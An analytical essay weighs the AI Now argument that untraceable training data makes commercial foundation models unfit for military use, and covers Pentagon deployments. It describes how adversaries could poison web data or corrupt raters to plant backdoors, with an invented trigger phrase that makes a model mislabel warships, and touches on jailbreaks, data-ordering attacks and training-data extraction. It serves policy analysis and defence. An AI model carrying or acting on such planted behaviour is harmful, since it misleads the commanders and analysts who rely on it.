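# Untraceable training data as an argument against military use of commercial AI models

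## How commercial models are trained and how armed forces use them

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that a company trains on very large amounts of data and that customers adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude all run on foundation models. The companies built these models mainly for civilian customers and trained them largely on text from the public web. Armed forces now also use them for office work and, in the United States, in the systems that handle intelligence and targets.

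*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial models may be unfit for military use because nobody can trace the data and labour behind them, and because the personal data in them can be used for surveillance and targeting. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group; Meredith Whittaker is president of Signal, the messaging service. Whether their argument rules out a given military use depends on how strangers' text gets into a model and what the military user asks the model to do.

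### From a web page to a model

In an invented example, a retired harbour worker keeps a website about the ships that call at one port. One page lists last month's arrivals and includes visitors' comments and the owner's name and telephone number.

The page enters the process when a crawler, a program that follows links across the web and copies the pages it reaches, saves a copy of it. AI developers run their own crawlers and also download the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that has copied billions of pages and gives the copies away. The copy comes with an address and a date, but no reliable information about who wrote the comments or whether the harbour worker still owns the site. Anyone who can edit the page before the crawler copies it can therefore add text to the archive.

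Developers then filter the text with software that strips out menus and advertisements, discards near-duplicates and scores the rest for quality, often using a small model trained to favour well-written prose. Some filters also look for pornography or for strings that resemble telephone numbers. The collection is far too large for people to read, so staff check samples. The filters mostly measure how well a text is written, so a false statement in good prose will usually pass, as will one odd sentence in an otherwise useful page.

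Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the harbour page into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The harbour page contributes a few of these small adjustments, and no entry in the finished weights corresponds to it. If the telephone number appeared on many pages, the model may be able to reproduce it exactly, but an engineer cannot get a list of sources by inspecting the weights.

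A pretrained model can reliably do little more than continue text. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and use tools. Developers pay people, many of them contractors, to write good answers and to compare pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that score highly. Developers also use other AI models as graders, and these have their own training histories.

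According to Khlaaf and colleagues, debates about military AI concentrate on the officer who approves a machine's decision and tend to overlook the paid workers who earlier wrote, sorted and scored the training data. One of these workers could, through malice or carelessness, give bad scores that degrade the model generally or only on chosen subjects.

Companies sometimes then fine-tune a commercial model for a military customer, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. This adjusts the existing weights, so effects of the original web text and raters can survive in the military version.

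### The basic terms

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Suppose the harbour worker lets the site's domain lapse, and a foreign intelligence service buys it and fills the pages with false statements that a naval pier is a ferry terminal. This is data poisoning if the service wants future models to repeat the falsehood.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Suppose poisoned pages have taught a model to call every vessel, even a warship, a fishing boat whenever a report contains the trigger phrase "grey heron at low tide". A tester who never types that phrase would find the model accurate. The false ferry terminal is poisoning without a backdoor, because it would appear in the answer to any ordinary question about the pier.

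Researchers measure backdoors by the attack success rate, the share of tests containing the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the model writes "fishing boat" in 90 of 100 reports that contain the heron phrase, the rate is 90 per cent.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The record of where data came from, who made it and what anyone did to it afterwards | For a satellite image: the sensor, the hour and each later edit |
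| Traceability | The ability to follow every part of a system back through its development to its source | An aircraft maker follows a cracked bolt back to one batch of steel |
| Personal data | Information that can identify or trace a person; Khlaaf and colleagues write "personally identifiable information" | The harbour worker's telephone number |
| Training-data extraction | Recovering text or images that a model learned from by querying it | A stranger gets a chatbot to print that number |
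| Supply-chain assurance | Evidence that a buyer can trust a system's parts, and their suppliers, for the intended use | Test records that tie a chip to a named factory |
| AI bill of materials | A structured list of the datasets, models, software and suppliers behind an AI system | An entry that names the commercial model under a military chatbot |
| Military-exclusive model | A model that a state trains for military use without building on a commercial one | A defence ministry trains a model from scratch on data it selected |

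### Summarising, recommending and acting

Khlaaf and colleagues are most concerned with military work known as ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). ISTAR systems show commanders conditions on the ground, in the air, at sea, in space and on computer networks, and link the sensors that gather information to the units that use it. The paper's example is the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can watch an area for hours and also attack. Armed forces usually use a language model later, once the sensors and intercepts have produced more material than analysts can read.

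Even a model used only to summarise or translate can affect targeting. An analyst might give it forty intercepted messages and get back a one-page summary, which can then be used to compile a target list. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a Democracy Now! interview, Khlaaf recounts an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of language models to translate Arabic intercepts. In one case, by this account, a model translated a word for "payment" as "payload", and people were put on a targeting list as a result, though someone caught the error.

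A model that recommends targets does more of the reasoning, because it picks out or ranks candidates for a strike, which a person then approves or rejects. Militaries call this decision support and distinguish it from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person in between. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Khlaaf thinks the distinction is superficial in practice because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which is known as automation bias. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, who has a similar worry and called the time operators have for review "exceedingly small". Cooper and Khlaaf could both be right, because an officer can make the final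 decision with very little to base it on.

The third arrangement is an agent, a model that acts through software tools. It issues commands that other programs carry out, such as searching a database, sending a message or ordering parts. Many steps may pass before a person reads anything. If hidden behaviour corrupts a command, the harm may be immediate, without anyone first having to be misled, as they would be by a corrupted summary.

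### Military use in December 2026

In 2024, the commercial examples in *Mind the Gap* were mostly sales pitches. Microsoft had suggested that images from DALL-E, OpenAI's picture generator, could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield, and the contractor Primer advertised a platform that would write targeting reports from open sources. Since then, the Pentagon has put commercial models into two very large programmes.

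GenAI.mil is a portal for general staff work. It opened with Gemini in December 2025 and added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Staff may use the ChatGPT version for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*).

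Officials have given figures for the portal's use that are hard to reconcile. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed its larger figure to the department's top AI officer. Both figures can be right only if the officials counted different things. Either way, use has grown steeply, since Mazol said there were roughly 80,000 generative AI users when the second Trump administration began. Many of them used models that the Air Force's research laboratory and others had built in-house. Mazol also said that commercial models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks.

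Agents are part of this, though it is unclear how large a part. A senior official said in the spring that staff had created 100,000 of them on the portal. In September another official complained anonymously of being unable to build any there (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The total does not show how many agents can change anything in other software.

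The Maven Smart System, supplied by the data company Palantir, is closer to the fighting. It merges data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up the selection and striking of targets. Maven is a platform, not a foundation model, and runs commercial language models alongside other software. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps widened access to it from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

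The AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said publicly that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That is about 340 targets a day.

Officials have also confirmed which commercial models Maven runs. Maven used Claude first. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent that all Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" and that operators were now using ChatGPT and Grok. The move followed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Palantir's technology chief also said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

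The models' role inside Maven is much less certain. According to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP dispatch from June 2026, Stanley stated under oath that Grok was in use within the programme. The dispatch quotes Stanley crediting Maven with enabling strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, but Fields (2026), in *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*, applies the same words to Grok itself. Stanley's list of Grok's functions includes planning, writing reports, forecasting supply needs and analysing an adversary's positions. It does not include choosing targets, although Stanley called the data centre behind Grok vital to missions that include targeting.

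AFP says the government acknowledged in March that the military was still using Claude in the Iran war. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports the same, citing CBS News's sources. Sources of *The Washington Post*, cited by Capital Brief, make the stronger claim that Claude was embedded in Maven while Maven produced real-time targeting and ranked targets by priority. A BBC story published by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), describes the work more modestly, as analysis of intelligence data. Khlaaf has said that the department confirmed Claude's use for targeting decisions, which goes further than the official statements do. It seems safest to treat the presence of Claude, Grok and ChatGPT in Maven as confirmed, and any role for them in picking targets as reported.

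The reported uses also include the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's figures. Press accounts attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings, and Khlaaf says it is unclear whether AI was the cause. None of these accounts connects the strike to a model's training data.

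Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI decision support, according to Sam Bresnick and Probasco's *The Data Is the Target* (2026). Adversaries can also use American products. Anthropic has disclosed that an Iran-linked group used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

### The Israeli targeting systems

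*Mind the Gap* cites three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, as precedents for AI in targeting. According to Yuval Abraham's 2024 reporting in +972 Magazine, on which the paper relies, Gospel marks buildings for attack, Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy signals when a marked person has gone home. Khlaaf and colleagues hold that all three depend on personal data and that the systems' errors contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza.

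All three are purpose-built military systems. As the paper says, none is a foundation model, so they cannot be evidence that a model trained on the open web carries planted behaviour. They are relevant to the other half of the argument, about using personal data to decide whom to strike, because they show how much harm error-prone predictions can do once officers act on them.

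## The AI Now argument as claims that can be checked

When Khlaaf and colleagues published *Mind the Gap* in October 2024, US policy on dangerous AI focused on whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The government required developers to report very large training runs, and some proposals would have stopped companies from publishing model weights. *Mind the Gap* objected that neither measure addressed the military uses already under way. Khlaaf and colleagues thought existing controls covered much of the hardware and software in AI. Their case against commercial models starts with what a model learns from its data, because they considered that new.

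### Eight premises and two conclusions

The paper does not number its premises, and it moves back and forth between two arguments. The integrity argument is about what an adversary could put into a model:

1. Developers build commercial models from web text and paid labour that nobody can trace back to its source.
2. An adversary can use this gap to plant behaviour, either by placing text where crawlers will collect it or by working through the people who prepare data and score answers.
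3. No available test or later training reliably finds and removes planted behaviour.
4. Military and safety-critical systems need traceability, because without it nobody can guarantee that the development process is uncompromised.

If all four hold, commercial models cannot give the security guarantees that military systems normally require.

The paper's evidence for these premises is uneven. A developer could refute the first by producing the records. To support the second, Khlaaf and colleagues quote researchers who found ways to "guarantee malicious examples will appear in web-scale datasets". But for an attack to work, the finished model must also act on those examples.

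The third premise has the weakest support. The paper calls poisoning and "sleeper agents" (models with backdoors) undetectable, citing the same poisoning research and a model uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Its evidence that defences fail comes from work on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Jailbreaks show that safety training is brittle, but it does not follow that a tester would miss a backdoor.

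The fourth premise follows ordinary safety engineering, but traceability proves less than it may seem to. A perfect record of the harbour worker's website would identify its owner but not show whether the owner lied.

The exposure argument is about what people can get out of a model:

5. The training data of commercial models include personal data, which developers collect from public websites or buy from data brokers.
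6. People with access to a model can get at this information, by extracting the text itself or by asking for inferences about a person or a group.
7. No available method reliably removes personal data from a model or stops it from contributing to military work.
8. Personal data is valuable for surveillance and targeting.

The conclusion here is that commercial models offer surveillance and targeting capabilities to anyone who can use them, including adversaries.

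To illustrate the value of personal data, Whittaker said in Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* that Ukraine cannot build anything like Israel's Lavender because it has no detailed surveillance data on Russia's population. The AI Now paper cites research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Researchers found that unlearning can help an attacker reconstruct the data that the developer wanted to remove. However, the study's title refers to "simple models", and commercial foundation models are not simple.

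The exposure argument is also less directly relevant to military purchases than the integrity argument. A foreign intelligence officer can query a public chatbot whether or not the Pentagon buys the same model, so refusing to buy it would not make the people whose data is already in it any safer. To that extent, the argument supports regulating developers. It counts against a military purchase when the armed forces use the model to draw conclusions about people, or when they fine-tune it on secret material. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* (2025), Khlaaf warned that outsiders might extract military data simply by observing the model's answers.

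### What the authors ask of policymakers

Khlaaf and colleagues end with five policy considerations. They want governments to treat personal data in training sets as a national security risk and to require traceability for every military use of AI. They want governments to find out whether anyone can develop a military-exclusive model without building on commercial sources, and whether such a model would be more accurate and keep intelligence safer. They also want restrictions on the flow of citizens' personal data, and of models trained on it, to adversaries. Finally, they suggest limiting the purposes for which intelligence agencies may receive personal data, because an agency that would need a warrant to demand information about its own citizens can buy it from a data broker and train a model on it.

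The AI Now paper's main conclusion is that separation "may be necessary", meaning that commercial models might have to be kept away from both military AI and people's personal data. This is well short of a call for a ban, and for military-exclusive models the paper proposes only an assessment.

The paper demands traceability much more firmly, saying that a mandate for military AI "will be necessary". If nobody can trace the data in commercial models, such a mandate would exclude all of them from military use, for payroll as well as targeting. A reviewer who accepts the mandate would then in effect accept separation, so the hedge matters less than it seems to.

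Khlaaf and the AI Now Institute have also stated the conclusion more strongly elsewhere. In its summary of the paper, the institute says that separate military systems "will be necessary". In 2025 Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes. The 2024 paper gives reasons to suspect this, but it does not compare the two kinds of model.

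### An intelligence unit

An invented case illustrates what the premises imply. An intelligence unit intercepts about 4,000 messages a day in a language that only six of its analysts can read. It buys access to a commercial model that runs on a secret network, but the developer gives the unit neither the weights nor the training data. The model translates the messages, writes a one-page summary each evening and proposes people for further surveillance. An analyst reads the summary, checks some of the translations and approves or rejects each name. An approved name leads to a tapped telephone. Nobody fires a weapon based on the approval alone, but the resulting file may later reach officers who choose targets.

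The case is close to existing practice. An Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models (Fortune, 2025) found that the Israeli military uses AI to search intercepted communications for suspicious speech and to learn its enemies' movements. The military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

Several things could go wrong in the invented unit, and only some of them have to do with untraced data.

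| What happens | Source of the problem | Would training only on military data prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out every message containing a phrase that an adversary planted on the web | Untraced web data | Yes, if no web text gets in |
| A hired rater has taught the model to play down one militia | Untraced labour | Only if the state can vouch for its own raters |
| The model confuses a caller with a namesake on an old web page and proposes the namesake | Personal data from the web | Partly, since the unit's own files also contain namesakes |
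| A caller who suspects that a machine is listening says something designed to mislead it | Manipulated input | No |
| The model translates "payment" as "payload" | Ordinary error | No |
| An outsider gains access, queries the model and recovers intercepts used to train it | Training-data extraction | No |

Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a military-exclusive model would not fix the inaccuracy of neural networks or stop attackers from extracting data by observing the model's output. Manipulated inputs are also a general problem, since the research their paper cites on them does not depend on who wrote the training text. That research covers attacks that transfer from one model to another, and the paper concludes that an attacker can always construct some that work on all existing foundation models.

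The concession narrows what the provenance argument can explain. As far as anyone knows, the mistranslated "payment" that put people on an Israeli targeting list was an ordinary error. A model trained entirely on vetted military text could make the same mistake, and might make it more often if that text contained little colloquial Arabic. Anyone who objects to AI in targeting because it makes mistakes, and not only because its training data is untraced, therefore has a reason to object to military-exclusive models as well.

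### Tasks outside the training data

*Mind the Gap* also makes the sweeping claim that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". The 2024 paper uses this claim only to explain why companies fine-tune general models on military data. Khlaaf and West repeated it in 2025 as a reason to doubt that such models can cope with war, where new situations are normal.

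Read literally, the claim was already false when the paper appeared. In December 2023 Google DeepMind had described FunSearch in *Nature*. In this system a language model writes programs, and other software scores them and keeps the best. FunSearch built a cap set (a collection of points, no three of which lie on a line) in eight dimensions that was larger than any previously known. AlphaEvolve, a similar system that the company announced in May 2025, improved on the best known solutions to about 20 per cent of a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The models could not have copied these results from their training data, because nobody had found them before.

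Khlaaf has since softened the wording. *Key Questions on the Role of Technology* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, March 2026) includes Khlaaf's view that generative models are "unlikely" to solve tasks outside their training data. In the August interview with Democracy Now!, Khlaaf called AI systems "very capable" but said that they fail in unfamiliar situations, especially in war. Khlaaf also put their baseline accuracy and reliability at 30 to 60 per cent, but without a named task and test, that figure cannot inform a decision about a particular use.

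A narrower version of the claim is still defensible. A model can make discoveries in mathematics and still be unreliable on the intercepts that matter most to the unit. In mathematics, software can often check each attempt and discard the failures. An analyst with a noisy recording in a village dialect usually has no such check, and the model may give a fluent answer whether it is right or wrong. Only tests on similar intercepts would show how reliable the model is on them.

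The provenance argument doesn't depend on either version. A model could translate every dialect perfectly and still leave out messages that contain a planted phrase. When poisoning works, it works because networks learn so readily from their training data. Planted behaviour may even be more dangerous in a very capable model, because analysts who have found the model right for a year will probably check it less.

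### Judging the risk by military standards

The 2024 paper says that commercial models may never reach the level of assurance that military deployment needs, but it does not specify that level. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that armed forces already have methods for deciding how safe a system must be, and that AI companies have persuaded governments to set those methods aside.

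The AI Now argument follows the risk analysis that engineers developed for nuclear power during the Cold War. Its pioneer, Chauncey Starr, separated the technical question of how large a risk is from the political question of how much risk people will accept. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society or person will bear. A risk threshold is the level above which someone must act to reduce the risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit equal to the risks people routinely accept in daily life, about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

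Once a threshold exists, the developer has to show that the system meets it. Engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Under the Pentagon's own standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers must eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk from the rest. The standard also defines how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying a vehicle as safe in general. By the same reasoning, a high score on a general AI benchmark is weak evidence that a model is fit to find targets.

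A threshold for acceptable use requires an estimate of how likely harm is in a particular use and how bad it would be. The possibility that someone has planted something in a model cannot separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, because it nearly always exists. In the intelligence unit, a reviewer would want to know how often the model proposes an innocent person, how often the analyst catches the mistake, and what happens to that person when the analyst doesn't.

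Khlaaf and West do not supply a numerical risk threshold. They acknowledge that there is no global agreement on risk tolerances for AI, want elected bodies and the public to set them, and say this could take years or decades. In the meantime, they want AI held to existing military standards. That works for equipment whose failures engineers can count. Their examples of thresholds are rates of death or failure, such as safety integrity levels, which grade equipment by how often it fails when needed. But a backdoor does not fail at a steady rate. It may do nothing for three years and then work every time when an adversary uses the trigger. Khlaaf and West note that safety and security affect each other, but a reviewer still has to find a way to measure planted behaviour against these thresholds.

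Khlaaf and West's rejection of the average human as a benchmark is also open to dispute. They argue that AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failure, and that traditional risk analysis dealt with systems, such as nuclear plants, whose work people could not do instead. People can translate, however. Without the model, the unit has six linguists and thousands of unread messages, and an unread message can also lead to deaths. A model that does better than tired linguists might still be too unreliable to propose people for surveillance, but a reviewer who never makes the comparison cannot know how much harm refusing the model would do.

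Khlaaf and West have a stronger case when they insist that AI companies should not assess their own products. Under Pentagon contracts reported by The Intercept and quoted by the AI Now Institute, AI companies are due to provide "risk forecasting", which includes predicting the dangers of their own future products. The Pentagon has little capacity to make its own assessments. According to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The article concludes that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required.

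### The Navy's warning and other responses

Both AI Now papers quote Jane Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, who warned of "inherent security vulnerabilities" in commercial models and wrote that the Navy did not recommend them for operational use.

According to Federal News Network, Rathbun's full sentence in the September 2023 memo advised against operational use "until" the Navy had investigated, identified and approved security controls for using the models in controlled environments. The memo's reported concerns were that the models save every prompt, that staff might leak sensitive information by typing it in, and that the answers might be false. They did not include training data. Khlaaf and colleagues also quote Craig Martell of the Pentagon's AI office, who compared typing something into a public AI tool to a "public release of that information". Both warnings are about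 what staff put into a model, and neither supports the claim that an adversary may have tampered with the model beforehand.

The Navy has since adopted commercial models. On 28 January 2026, its senior leaders, including the chief information officer, ordered all commands to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April, according to CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026). The order does not necessarily contradict the memo, since a government platform with access controls is the kind of environment Rathbun had in mind. A week before the order, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) still listed the 2023 guidance among its references. GenAI.mil also forbids staff to enter personally identifiable information. That rule protects the people in Navy files but does not address personal data already in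 the models.

No official, developer or scholar appears to have published a direct reply to either AI Now paper. The closest thing to an exchange is the 2025 DefenseScoop article, which followed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The reporter asked how the department had vetted the models, and included Khlaaf's warning about poisoned training data alongside the answers. A defence official said the department was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" and declined to say more. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond. Anthropic cited its safety testing, an international certificate for its management of AI, and rankings in which its Claude models resisted jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) better than others. Those rankings measure resistance to manipulated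 inputs and don't show whether anyone had planted behaviour in Claude's training data.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, gave the most sympathetic response in the article. He imagined an officer passing on an assessment written with a commercial model, and asked what would happen if China had had access to the training data and the model was producing the opposite of what it should. He offered no evidence that this had happened. He proposed that both the companies and the government test the models, so that commanders could have a measure of confidence in them before operational use. Such testing would require considerably less than the traceability mandate Khlaaf and colleagues propose.

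Scholars have mostly repeated the argument without testing it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, restates the exposure claim and cites *Mind the Gap*. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of defence research, reports a view from open sources that armed forces must develop their own language models to adopt the technology fully. It mentions tampering and the protection of sensitive information as concerns to address in the process.

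*Stop Saying "AI"*, by Wood, Robbins and colleagues, uses the military as its case study and objects that most critiques target "AI" as such, although the word covers many systems with different jobs and limitations. The objection applies to the argument in *Mind the Gap*, which distinguishes foundation models from systems such as Lavender but is less careful about the jobs these systems do. A traceability mandate for every military use would treat translating a weather report like selecting a person for surveillance. In the intelligence unit, one of the six linguists can check a translation against the original message in a minute or two, but nobody can check a proposed name without investigating the person.

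## Finding out where a model's training data came from

The reviewer has to find out what data the intelligence unit's model was trained on before estimating whether an adversary tampered with it. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that nobody can trace this data for a commercial model, and that military systems need traceability to "guarantee that no aspect of the development pipeline is compromised". The reviewer therefore has to check whether the records are really missing and whether having them would provide that guarantee.

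### Traceability in safety-critical software

Civil aviation has one of the strictest forms of traceability. Under DO-178C, the standard for flight software, engineers start from written requirements, such as that the aircraft must sound a warning if it descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. They break these into more detailed requirements, link each of those to the lines of code that carry it out, and link both to tests. If a tool such as a compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor) could introduce an error that no later check would catch, they also have to show that the tool is reliable.

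An inspector can follow the links from the gear warning to its code, or from any line of code back to the requirement it serves. Tracing code back to requirements is especially useful for security. If the tests never run some of the code, the engineers must explain why it is there or remove it. This should expose a hidden function that silenced the warning on a certain date, because no requirement calls for it.

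A language model has no links between requirements and the weights that meet them. Developers could trace the ordinary software they write to crawl pages, filter them and run the training. But nobody writes a requirement for how the model should translate a particular dialect word, and nobody can point to the few weights that translate it. Khlaaf and colleagues describe training data as providing the "underlying specifications" of an AI system. If so, strangers wrote the specification one page at a time without meaning to, as when a harbour worker listed last month's arrivals. An inspector who found that list in the training data could not work out which of the model's answers depend on it. No requirement calls for any particular weight, so the inspector also could not use the requirements to decide which weights to delete.

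### Four questions about a corpus

What the reviewer can hope for instead is a record of the corpus, the whole collection of data that a developer trained the model on. Asking where the data came from can mean any of these questions:

1. Which files did the developer use?
2. Where and when did someone collect them?
3. Who wrote the content?
4. Is the content trustworthy?

A careful developer can answer the first two questions. It can list every file with a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The crawler supplies the address and the date. The whole record for the harbour page would fit on one line of a spreadsheet.

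Authorship is much harder to trace, because most websites don't record it reliably. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) gives the example of a university website that offers datasets for download. The university may have made the datasets, or it may be hosting them for others, perhaps letting anyone upload whatever they like. Wikipedia keeps better records than most sites, since it logs the time and account for every edit, but editors don't have to prove who they are. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes how the Russian-linked Pravda Network placed manipulated content in some of Wikipedia's language editions.

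A text may be false even when its author is known. A defence ministry's press release may mislead on purpose, while an anonymous ship-spotter may be right every time. Judging the content requires comparing it with other evidence, which nobody can do for trillions of words. Software can help, but Hershkovitz warns that screening tools struggle when an attacker has designed the poisoned samples to look valid.

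### Whether traceability guarantees a clean pipeline

Even for ordinary software, traceability cannot guarantee that a program has no backdoor. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor into other programs even though neither their source code nor the compiler's own shows any sign of it. An inspector who traced every requirement to its source code would therefore miss the backdoor.

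Forty years later, someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression package found on most Linux systems. Jia Tan had spent more than two years making useful contributions and had become one of the project's maintainers. The project's records showed which account had added the malicious files, but the person behind it has not been publicly identified. An engineer named Andres Freund discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. Other developers could then use the records to review everything Jia Tan had contributed.

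Khlaaf and colleagues also mention data-ordering attacks, in which someone with access to the training process changes only the order in which the model is trained on its data. A list of files would miss this completely, because every file would be genuine and every hash would match. To catch it, the developer would also need a trustworthy record of the training run. The example supports AI Now's demand to trace the whole pipeline and not just the data, but it also shows how much a guarantee would have to cover.

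Sherman finds that access controls and encryption, which work well against theft and leaks, would not adequately protect against poisoned training data. They stop outsiders from altering a file after the developer has collected it, but they don't catch text that was already false when the crawler copied it.

The reviewer should therefore treat traceability as an aid to investigation. Suppose an intelligence service learns that an adversary has bought 300 lapsed domains. A developer with good records can check whether pages from those domains are in the corpus and which versions of the model were trained on them. Without those records, the developer can only guess, and may retire a sound model or keep a poisoned one in service.

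### What developers disclose

There is little public evidence about where commercial models' training data came from. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the index, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made others stricter. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to provide.

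Training data is one of the subjects companies disclose least about. The index covers it mainly through two groups of indicators, one on how the company acquired the data, including any use of paid labour, and one on properties such as size, languages and subject matter.

| Company and model | Data acquisition (12 indicators) | Data properties (5 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
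| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 31% | 15% |

OpenAI, Google and xAI supply the models on GenAI.mil, but those models are newer than the ones the index covers. Wan and colleagues found that model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model, generally lack essential information about the model.

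IBM's result shows that a company can disclose far more than its competitors do. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences come largely from companies' own choices, although copyright lawsuits give all of them a reason to disclose less. But full marks still fall far short of making training data traceable. For most kinds of data, the index requires only the five largest sources, so IBM could satisfy it without listing a site as small as the harbour worker's. Granite is also a modest model, which IBM says cost about $10 million to build.

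Two laws now require developers to disclose information about training data. One, the European Union's AI Act, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives sizes in very broad ranges: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl. In the space for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists only kinds of website, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services.

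OpenAI gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so someone else presumably copied the earliest pages. The summary also applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so a customer cannot use it to see what changed between releases.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013, which created Civil Code section 3111, has required developers to post documentation of their training data before releasing a system to Californians. The documentation must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain personal information. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It names no dataset, acknowledges that some of the data may include personal information, and gives about 2018 as the start of collection.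 Anthropic's early filing was also general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

xAI is fighting the law in court. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports the company's argument that competitors could use an incomplete list of its sources to decide which data to gather for themselves. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to disclose stays in force in the meantime. A company whose model runs inside Maven is thus asking judges to let it keep even a high-level summary of its data private. It may have told the Pentagon more in confidence.

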